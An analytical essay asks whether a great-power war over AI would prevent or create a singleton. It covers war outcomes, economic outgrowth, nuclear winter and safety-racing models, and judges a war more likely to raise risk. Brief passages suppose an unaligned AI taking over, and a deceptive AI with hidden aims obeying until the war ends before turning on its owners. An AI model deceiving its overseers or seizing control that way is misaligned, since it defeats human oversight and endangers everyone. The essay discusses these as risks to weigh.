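Europe's states fought so often that nobody can neatly separate the effects of competition from those of war. Fear of defeat surely made some kings more willing to reform. But many of the advantages of division came from borders alone. French writers whose work the censors had banned could publish it in the Netherlands even when the two countries were at peace.

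The economist Robin Hanson has more recently raised a worry he calls cultural drift. He thinks cultures improve partly as species do, through variety and selection. A few centuries ago the world had many small, poor cultures, and famine, disease or invasion could quickly weaken or destroy one that adopted harmful customs. Today there are a few huge, rich cultures whose elites hold increasingly similar opinions. Their customs change fast but seldom face such severe tests, so harmful changes can build up. His main example is the fall in birth rates. A singleton with one official culture would be the extreme case, because it could go wrong for centuries without a competitor to overtake it.

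Hanson's theory supports a war between superpowers less than it might seem to. War was one of the pressures that used to eliminate cultures, but a superpower war would not bring back thousands of separate cultures and could easily leave fewer than before. Selection also favours customs that help a culture survive and spread, and those customs may be horrible. Empires that enslaved conquered people, for example, often did very well. To call the result of competition an improvement, a supporter of the fifth premise needs a standard other than survival and spread, such as what people would accept after hearing all sides and living as they chose for a while. That standard requires freedom of speech and movement, which wartime governments tend to restrict.

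Kant and Scheidel also assume that rulers need their people's work and taxes. If AI removed that need, several powers might remain, each with a government that had no practical reason to listen to its people.

### Large enough to reset the world, small enough to survive

All of these theories, except parts of Gilpin's, draw on wars that somebody could win. Gilpin thought it very doubtful that two nuclear powers could keep a war limited, and unlikely that either could escape terrible devastation. He quotes the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who believed that the possibility of all-out nuclear war had destroyed any rational relationship between violence and the aims of foreign policy. If both sides were in ruins, there might be no victor strong enough to build the kind of order Ikenberry describes and no occupier to establish Olson's free legal system. In 1784 Kant raised the possibility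 that human conflict would end by annihilating civilisation, along with the cultural progress that conflict had produced.

A supporter of the reset can answer that the war should be limited, perhaps to a fight over Taiwan in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. That would be far less terrible, but it would also give governments less reason to rebuild the international order. The Korean War killed millions of people, and governments still didn't rebuild the order afterward. The argument works only if the war is bad enough to change how the great powers deal with one another but mild enough to leave them able to negotiate.

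Nobody could count on a war of the right size. Gilpin writes that nations have often chosen war but have seldom if ever knowingly begun a hegemonic one. In 1914 European leaders began what looked like a fairly minor conflict, and it ended Europe's domination of world politics. Thucydides has the Athenians correctly warn the Spartans about the influence of accident in war, but the Spartans fight anyway.

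Nuclear weapons already provide much of what the fourth premise requires of a post-war order, because they make it nearly impossible for one great power to conquer another. People fear an aligned singleton largely because superintelligence might end that protection. The superpowers had a similar fear in the 1980s about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. A war would not remove the fear for long, since scientists would still know how to build advanced AI and the danger would return once chips were available again.

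### Which premises stand

The first premise is reasonable for a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, if a delay of a few years is enough. Whether the second holds depends on which country rebuilds faster. The third has happened before, but 1919 and Korea show that it can't be relied on, and the peace after 1945 depended heavily on how the United States chose to use its victory.

The fourth is the weakest. None of these theories explains what would stop one power from pulling ahead again once AI development resumed, and wars have often produced larger and more centralised states. The fifth is probably half right. Kant and Scheidel give good reasons to think that a world of several powers can correct mistakes that an empire would preserve, at least while rulers need their people. But that supports having several powers, which the world already has.

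## Would a war prevent a singleton or create one?

The reset argument works only if a war leaves several powers standing, but a war could leave only one. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, some well-known people wanted it to threaten or fight the Soviet Union. Two of the most famous hoped for a world government, so they saw war as a route to something like a singleton.

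### Four ways a war could end

One side might win so clearly that nobody could stop it from finishing its AI and dominating the world. The war might instead end in a stalemate, with both governments still in power and holding nuclear weapons. Both countries might collapse. Or people on both sides might lose control of their AI, which could then become an unaligned singleton.

A dominant victor is most likely if the fighting wrecks one country's AI industry or nuclear forces and spares the other's. A stalemate is more likely if both sides keep nuclear weapons in reserve, and collapse is more likely if they fire them in large numbers. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell described such a collapse in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), written days after Hiroshima. He expected that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would wipe out every large city and leave small farming communities that lacked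 the skill to make more bombs. Loss of control becomes more likely when commanders hand weapons and research to barely tested AI because they fear that the enemy will do it first.

The outcome also depends on the kind of war. Limited strikes on data centres would probably end in stalemate, since both governments would survive and could soon install new chips. A war over Taiwan might also end in stalemate, or in a victory that the winner would need years to turn into dominance. A general nuclear war would be much more likely to end in collapse, perhaps leaving a country that had stayed out of it as the strongest in the world.

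Even a war that usually ends without a victor can make an aligned singleton more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an aligned singleton is 40% without a war. A war has a 30% chance of producing a dominant victor with an aligned AI, a 40% chance of stalemate, a 10% chance of collapse and a 20% chance of uncontrolled AI. The race resumes after a stalemate, and if the chance of an aligned singleton is again 40%, this adds 16 percentage points to the 30% from outright victory, for a total of 46%. On these figures, war makes an aligned singleton less likely only if the chance after a stalemate is below 25%. Anyone who argues that war would prevent an aligned singleton by resetting the race has to explain why the chance would fall that far in the second race.

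### How war concentrates AI

In peacetime, several American and several Chinese companies compete for the lead in AI. A government at war has good reasons to merge its AI companies into a single project, such as pooling their compute and having fewer sites to guard. If both governments did this, the number of serious competitors would fall to two before either side had won the war.

Governments also gain emergency powers in wartime, which they sometimes give back. The US government, for example, took control of the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. But it needed the cooperation of railway workers, investors and voters throughout. A government that had replaced much of its workforce with AI would be under less pressure to give up control.

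Secrecy can also outlast the fighting. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to cooperate on atomic energy, but according to the editors' notes to Russell's article, an American law of 1946 restricted the exchange of information. Britain had helped develop the bomb but had to build its own, which it first tested in 1952. If an AI project stayed secret in the same way, outsiders would find it very hard to check whom its systems obeyed.

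A victor could also seize the loser's surviving chips, power stations, models and engineers. This doesn't always favour a single power, because wars often have several winners. After the Second World War, the Americans and the Soviets each took German rocket scientists home and then built missiles to aim at the other.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A victor might not need to conquer anyone else. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, explores a peaceful route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the richer one keeps the same proportional lead. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, so growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson represents this with the formula

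Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 units of output and another with 40. By the time the larger economy has grown fiftyfold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the larger has 96% of the total. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Trade makes it harder to pull ahead, because countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if every country began growing this way at once, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share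 to about 70%. Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if output doubled every year, an economy that had shrunk by two thirds would recover in under two years.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader. They can take a robot apart to see how it works, and the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies could make a lot of money by having their AI direct German factories, for example, but the new machines would be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, but he doesn't know whether it would.

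Davidson sets military action aside, but a war could supply much of that effort. Governments at war ban trade with the enemy, guard their research and stop companies from making profitable sales. A war could also push a country past the halfway mark. Suppose the United States has 40 units of output, China 30 and everyone else 30. If war halves both countries' economies, the United States has 20 of the remaining 65 units, or 31%, while the countries that stayed out have 46%. If it then takes over what is left of China's economy, it has 54%. (This assumes that a ruined and hostile country would go on producing for its conqueror, which is doubtful.)

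It is hard to predict how quickly technology would spread. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected leaks to become much rarer once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff. On this view, even a small country with a big enough head start could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Technology can also spread slowly when nobody is hiding it. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But Japan, South Korea and China caught up much faster, and China is a better guide than Mali to how a rival superpower would do.

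A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have an economy that nobody on Earth could match. A November podcast episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) considers whether the United States could shut its rivals out of space. SpaceX might give it about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is in service. The rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by striking launch sites, so an attempt to make a lead permanent could start a war even if the leader had gained its lead peacefully.

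### What could keep both sides standing

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect a stalemate, because a losing government can still threaten its enemy's cities. If the enemy stops before overthrowing it, the loser keeps its scientists and whatever AI it has left. The Forethought episode discusses whether American dominance in space could end that protection, partly through the interceptors planned for the Golden Dome missile shield. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it, though rivals might not want to rely on that restraint.

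Copying can also keep a losing side in the race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, using a design that spies had stolen from the highly secret Manhattan Project. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief who gets a complete copy has everything except the chips to run it on. A country whose data centres had been destroyed would therefore benefit much less from stealing one.

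If the war destroyed industry on both sides, neither could quickly build the AI needed to dominate the other. Countries that had stayed out would have time to catch up, and the world might end up with more than two powers. But one of those powers could still pull ahead later, especially if its factories had survived the war.

### When one country had the bomb

In his 1945 article, Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and enough troops to protect the world's uranium. He doubted that either the United States or the Soviet Union would agree. Less desirably, America could use its temporary superiority to make every country outside its alliance disarm. If this took "one or two wars", he wrote, they would be brief and end in American victory, and a new League of Nations under American leadership could then keep the peace. He expected respect for international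 justice to prevent Washington from doing this. If neither happened, he hoped one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe".

Russell was blunter in a private letter from September 1945, which David Blitz quotes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* He told his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire, though he said he "should not dream of advocating" this.

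In a 1948 article, *The Outlook for Mankind*, Russell ranked four possible outcomes. His first choice was an agreement to divide the world into two zones, his second was an early war that America won, and his third was a Russian victory. Although he loathed Stalin's government, he considered a draw "worst of all" because each side would presumably prepare for another war. Supporters of a strategic reset are hoping for something close to such a draw.

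Scholars disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Blitz says he did not, because he wanted only to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of it. The difference between threatening war and advocating it is real but fairly small. Russell later told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In May 1948 he wrote to an American correspondent that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that war would be worthwhile even if it left Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries".

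The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, would have given the Soviet Union no such choice. According to *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. He believed world government was inevitable but could never come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Blair quotes him saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair was a journalist writing just after von Neumann's death, so his account is weaker evidence than Russell's own articles and letters.

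Some American officials held similar views. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he publicly recommended preventive war. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that the idea had already reached the White House. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had forwarded a 1947 report that recommended being ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. They bracketed those passages so that President Truman could consider them carefully.

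Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, attacked the argument that one final war was the quickest way to world government. Time's *Pax Americana* quotes him as saying that "Americans as conquerors would be tragically miscast". NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950 that Blitz quotes, warned that many people would doubt the justice of a surprise attack, so that even after a victory it would be difficult "to create a satisfactory international order".

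A war might not have succeeded anyway. The Harmon Report, a military study of May 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that planners then assumed in their emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. By 1950 the Soviets also had their own bombs, probably between 10 and 60 according to Time's *Background For War* (1950). Time expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe. Soviet leaders could then have moved their industry there, leaving the Americans to bomb or invade their allies' countries. Time called preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense". Russell had already said in an October 1947 speech, reported by the New Zealand news agency NZPA, that a war between Russia and America would finish the countries of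 Western Europe as important nations.

The two superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and came close to war over Cuba. But for four decades they lived with roughly the division of the world that Russell had most wanted and thought unlikely, until the Soviet Union broke up without a nuclear war. This shows that a nuclear war between them was not inevitable, but they may have been lucky, so it doesn't prove that waiting was the safer choice.

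The American nuclear monopoly is also the closest precedent for a brief lead in a decisive technology, and the United States did not use it to become a singleton. This was partly because of restraint, but the Harmon Report suggests that military weakness was a large part of the reason. A country whose superintelligence could disable every enemy missile would not face the military obstacles of 1949, only the moral and political ones.

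### Does war build larger states?

The historian Ian Morris thinks war has tended to make states larger and, eventually, safer. In *The Evolution of War*, Morris (2012) argues that the rise of farming made it harder for the losers of a conflict to move away, so winners absorbed them into larger societies. The governments of these societies suppressed violence at home and, as a side effect, made people richer. Stanford Classics, summarising his later book, puts the chance of dying violently at 10–20% in the Stone Age and less than 1% in the twentieth century, despite two world wars.

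Morris believes that dominant powers act as "globocops", which, according to Publishers Weekly's *War! What Is It Good For?*, keep the peace by deterring others from breaking it. If he is right, war is one of the main ways that power becomes concentrated, so anyone who fears a singleton has an extra reason to fear war. He also gives people who favor a singleton some reason for hope, because he thinks that conquest often led to peace.

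Critics have objected to the politics as well as the history. Davies, in *Blood and leviathan*, reads the book as an endorsement of imperialism, including the British Empire. John Q (2019), in *No true war is bad?*, finds Morris's argument even stranger than the claim that war speeds up technology. The Daily Beast's *War! What Is It Good For?* quotes Calgacus, a Caledonian chieftain who faced a Roman army in AD 83, on the Romans: "They make a wasteland and call it peace!" People killed in a conquest get none of the safety that follows, and any descendants they have may wait centuries for it.

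Morris accepts that some wars broke large societies apart. According to Peter Turchin, a sympathetic reader, Morris divides wars into productive ones, which created larger societies, and unproductive ones, which only caused suffering. A government can't use this division to decide whether to fight, because a war's category depends on how it turns out.

The pattern also has large exceptions. Europe's many wars after the fall of Rome never reunited it for long. The two world wars destroyed or weakened several empires, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Nuclear weapons make it even harder for one state to absorb another. Morris's long-run trend is therefore decent evidence that war can concentrate power, but poor evidence that a war between the United States and China would do so.

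### A victor's singleton and a peaceful one

A war would prevent a singleton only if several powers survived it and something then kept any of them from winning the next race. Otherwise the war would only delay the singleton or change who rules it. In that case, the comparison also depends on whether a singleton that grew out of a war would be better or worse than one that formed in peace.

A singleton created by war would probably be worse than one formed peacefully. Its rulers would have gained power by being good at war, and they would already have secret AI projects and emergency powers. Their new subjects would include millions of people who had lost relatives in the fighting and might want revenge, which would give the rulers a reason to keep everyone under surveillance. A federation negotiated by governments could start with written limits on its power. Even a country that had simply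 outgrown the others might still want to trade with them, and Davidson suggests it might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

But a singleton that formed without a war could also be terrible. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup would be unusually willing and able to do what it takes to outgrow the world. If a democracy could defeat a cruel dictatorship that was about to dominate everyone, the democracy's singleton might well be better, even after a war.

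But a government that starts a preventive war over AI can't count on that result. It attacks because it expects to fall behind, and the country it attacks may already have better AI, more chips and stronger allies. The attack would give that country a reason to merge its AI companies, keep their work secret and make sure nobody could threaten it again. If that country then won, the war would have helped create the singleton the attacker wanted to prevent.

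## How much would a war add to the risk of lasting catastrophe?

A war might stop one power from dominating the world and still make the long-run future worse, or end it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls great-power war a risk factor, a term from medicine for something that makes disease more likely, as smoking does. Even if most people survived it, a war could make an existential catastrophe more likely, for example by pushing governments to develop new plagues or rush AI development.

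In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guessed that it would be a tenth lower if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, so great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. That figure averages futures with and without a war. If, for illustration, the chance of a war were one in three, a war that actually happened would add about 5 points. This is probably somewhat too high, because part of Ord's tenth comes from states preparing for wars that never break out. It also covers everything from a naval battle to a nuclear war, which differ enormously in danger.

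### Famine after a nuclear war

Fires started by a nuclear war could kill more people than the bombs themselves. Very large fires may lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate that the bombs and this nuclear winter together could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

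The scientists who made that estimate put six different amounts of soot into a climate model. They used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to simulate crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed if all international food trade stopped. Four of their scenarios show the range.

| Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
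|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 larger | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 larger | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 larger | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last row is for a war with attacks on seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China. It is a poor guide to a war between the United States and China alone, because China has only several hundred warheads. The rows with 250 and 500 weapons may be closer to such a war, though they are for attacks on Indian and Pakistani cities.

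How many people starve depends heavily on what governments do. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world's harvests would shrink by up to half. But there would still be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, ate all the crops they now feed to animals and wasted nothing at home. Other researchers think that measures such as moving crops to warmer places and growing seaweed could prevent most famine deaths even in a severe nuclear winter, provided that countries kept trading. That cooperation would be hard to count on, since several governments restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008 during a price rise that was tiny by comparison.

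Newer studies have mostly added detail. PreventionWeb describes a simulation of corn harvests at 38,572 locations with 5 to 165 million tons of soot. In the worst case, corn production fell by about 80%. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports on a University of Exeter study of a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the northern hemisphere cooled by an average of about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia cooled by up to 5°C. The disruption lasted about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot fell on the southern hemisphere, which people often imagine as a refuge.

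Both studies take as given the amount of soot, which is what scientists disagree about most. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that researchers largely agree the world would cool a great deal if large amounts of soot reached the stratosphere, but disagree about whether that much would. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, which is possible but doesn't show that their calculations are wrong.

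The division is also less neat than this. A commenter on the forum post *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that full firestorms form in the models from Rutgers University and Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, but not in the one from Los Alamos. In 1945, Hiroshima had a firestorm, while Nagasaki burned without one. The commenter thinks about a hundred firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter, and recommends estimating how many would form instead of averaging models that differ on whether they form at all.

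The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, does not settle the matter. Its committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling and gave no death toll. The committee thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them, which makes the 4,400-weapon scenario look extreme. It found that uncertainty builds at every step from the explosion to the harvest and is especially large in how cities burn and how people respond.

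Giving the low-soot view an even chance of being right roughly halves the expected famine deaths, which for 500 weapons still leaves more than a billion. Even without much soot, hunger could spread far beyond the countries at war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that a "limited" exchange could disrupt food, water, power and finance together, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. The announcement of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026*, given at Stanford by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says that estimates of the deaths range from none to everyone on Earth, and that no federal agency has started a research programme to narrow the range.

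### Would the survivors rebuild?

Even the worst scenario in the table leaves roughly a billion people alive, about as many as lived in 1800. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill nearly everyone in every kind of environment and leave the rest unable to support themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly. Australia might grow as much wheat as before the war, because cooler weather would suit it. *No Place to Hide?*, a comparison of how well different regions could withstand global disasters, also finds Australia fairly resilient, though droughts, floods and fires could weaken its position.

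These survivors would probably rebuild. They would have books, tools, scrap metal and crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so it doesn't seem to need extraordinary luck. The survivors would also have plenty of time. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any year. Even if recovery took ten thousand years, the natural risk of extinction over that period would be only about 1%.

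Recovering an industrial civilisation may be harder than recovering farming, since the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It also began with easily reached coal, and people have now burned much of that. Survivors would at least know that engines and electricity were possible. Modern farmers depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, so many people might die while relearning older methods. Survivors could also fight again, or face a new disease without working hospitals.

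Ord's estimates suggest that permanent failure is unlikely but not negligible. He gave nuclear war a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the century. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time were one in twenty (again an invented figure), the chance of such a war causing permanent ruin would be 2%. No global civilisation has ever collapsed, so we have no evidence to rule out a figure several times higher or lower.

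Full recovery would also bring back the danger from advanced AI, perhaps under worse governments than today's.

### Pathogens and autonomous weapons

Engineered diseases are a more plausible route to extinction than bombs because they spread by themselves. Experts disagree widely about the danger. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at one in thirty over the century, while Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie thought extinction from them extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. By one estimate, natural diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, who had no immunity to them.

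A plague is a poor weapon for most purposes because it is likely to spread back to the attacker's own people. But a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI might want a plague to threaten with instead, even if it never meant to release it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. A war would make secret programmes more tempting and inspections nearly impossible, and each additional laboratory would add to the risk of an accident.

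War could also undermine restraint in ordinary science. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. Nobody has made one yet, but the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not be able to fight them. A halt works only as long as every country able to make them observes it.

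Autonomous weapons have no obvious way of killing everyone by themselves, but they could make other disasters worse. Rendall and colleagues note that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems, and that the superpowers spent decades developing rules for nuclear crises but have nothing similar for advanced AI. After a long war fought with drones and robots, software might also directly control large parts of each army, so an AI with hidden aims that turned against its owners would already have weapons.

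### How rivals trade safety for speed

A war could also leave AI misaligned when it would otherwise have been aligned. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why competition might raise this risk. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity,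 so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams can see how capable the other is, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.4. That would give the rival about a 40% chance of success, worth about 0.4. If the rival accepts defeat, it has an 80% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.4. It therefore gains nothing by cutting corners, but it would have a reason to overtake the leader if the leader were any more careful. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

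| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| War, lead unchanged | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| War halves the lead | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| War doubles the lead | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

This is a serious problem for the idea of a strategic reset, because in this model the leader's advantage lets it be careful. If war doubles enmity, the lead must also double to keep the risk the same, and a leader that far ahead is more likely to become a singleton.

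A war might reduce the number of competitors, which usually helps in the model. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average chance of disaster is then about 67% with five teams and an enmity of 0.5, and about the same with two teams and an enmity of 1. Merging five companies into two national projects would therefore just offset that rise in enmity.

Wartime secrecy may not change the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams have an enmity of 1 and each knows its own capability, the chance of disaster is 67% whether or not they can see each other's progress. The danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, but governments at war would at least know their own.

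The percentages come from invented inputs, so only the direction of the changes is informative. The model also includes only the drawbacks of safety work, but militaries want weapons that follow orders, so some alignment work would make an AI more useful in battle. That work might not help with the most dangerous failures, since a deceptive AI could obey perfectly until the war was over.

### Would losing compute make the race safer?

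*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't account for computing power or time, so it leaves out the main reason to think a war might help, which is that a chip shortage that slowed everyone down would give safety researchers longer to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of ability before the next level arrives. A shortage could reverse this. But the paper also argues that fierce competition moves people and AI labour away from safety and into building more capable systems and fending off adversaries, and war is an extreme form of competition.

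A war that destroyed the chip supply would slow safety research as well as capability research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half of a lab's compute going to capability research and 5% to safety. During an agreed pause, the lab can stop capability research and continue safety research while its stock of chips grows. In the earlier example of a chip shortage, the world had 180 units of compute after two years of war instead of 900. Five per cent of 900 is 45 units, so a wartime project would have to spend a quarter of its compute on safety to match that, which military leaders would probably refuse to do if they were losing.

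Delay can even increase the danger if it comes while a dangerous model is in use. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts part of the risk for each month that such a model is in use. At 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is about 16%. If a war extended this period by 15 months, the chance would rise to about 28%, unless the extra research cut the monthly risk nearly in half. A shortage that came before anyone had built such a model would not add this risk.

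A chip shortage that hit some countries harder than others could raise or lower the risk of disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled how the price of compute affects spending on safety. Making compute cheaper for a developer that was much more careful than its rivals often made a disaster less likely, but doing so for one that was only somewhat more careful could make it more likely. A war that cut off the more reckless country's chips might therefore reduce the risk only if the difference in caution was large, and no government can be sure beforehand which country's chips a war would cut off.

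Peaceful restraint would also be harder to restore. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race, slow down or pause. If they think the risk of disaster is low, racing is a stable outcome, and firms that are tied can't sustain a joint slowdown permanently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys such models and notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A strategic reset that left two secretive governments roughly tied would come close to these conditions.

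War seems more likely to add to the pressure to trade safety for speed than to reduce it. It would almost certainly increase hostility, possibly for decades, whereas the chip shortage would end when new factories opened. The most favorable scenario is an early war, before AI is very dangerous, that stops chip production for years and is followed by a real peace.

### What would happen to people's values?

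Nick Beckstead argued in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) that a disaster that humanity recovers from can still change the future if the people who rebuild have different values. Disasters that kill a large part of humanity are much more likely than extinction, and they could interrupt progress towards peace and tolerance that may have depended on luck. If they were twenty times as likely as extinction, and each reduced the future's value by 5%, the two risks would matter equally.

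In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says he expects the culture that followed a great catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and morally open-minded. He also thinks the world is more democratic today than it would usually be if history were rerun, so if existing democracies were destroyed, others might not replace them. He offers no evidence for either expectation.

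Research on real wars supports only part of the first claim. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly twenty studies covering more than forty countries. People who had experienced more violence tended to join more local groups, participate more in community life and behave more generously in experiments. In Burundi, for example, people from communities that had suffered more violence gave more to their neighbours.

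This generosity may not extend to outsiders. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, researchers asked people to divide small rewards with an anonymous partner. Those who had been most affected by war as children or young adults shared more equally with partners from their own group, but not with outsiders. A study in Tajikistan found that war can damage trust even within a village when neighbours have fought each other. The survivors of a great-power war might therefore cooperate very well at home but be less willing to make a treaty with their former enemies, which matters more for AI than cooperation at home.

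These wars were also far smaller than a nuclear war would be, and outside aid usually arrived. Famine may be a better comparison for the worst cases. In a 1980 review of accounts of severe food shortages, the anthropologist Robert Dirks found that people often share more at first, then help only close relatives, and may finally abandon even them.

The claim about democracy is harder to test because we can't rerun history. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and only 12 in 1942. If Germany had won the Second World War, there might be very few now, which supports MacAskill's claim. A nuclear war could also hit democracies unusually hard. In the 4,400-weapon scenario, five of the seven countries attacked are democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. But Australia and New Zealand, two of the countries most likely to be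 able to feed themselves afterwards, are also democracies.

War has sometimes widened people's moral concern. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 largely in response to Nazi crimes. The loss of democracy counts against war only if democracy would survive under the singleton. Someone who expects the singleton to be a dictatorship would see democracy at risk either way, though a war might leave more places where people could try to rebuild it.

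### Could a small war frighten states into agreement?

A defender of war can reply that all this applies mainly to a very large war. A short fight without nuclear weapons might kill thousands rather than billions, and frighten both governments into regulating AI together. Forethought's essay cites Egypt and Israel, which went to war in 1973 and signed a peace treaty in 1979, as an example of how fast hostile countries can become partners. But the United States brokered that treaty and gave both countries a great deal of aid, and no outside power could do the same for the United States and China.

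Fear can also lead governments to arm. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. But the Soviet Union, which had backed down from a position of weakness, then built up its nuclear forces until they matched America's. A country that lost a limited war because its AI was worse might likewise decide to catch up.

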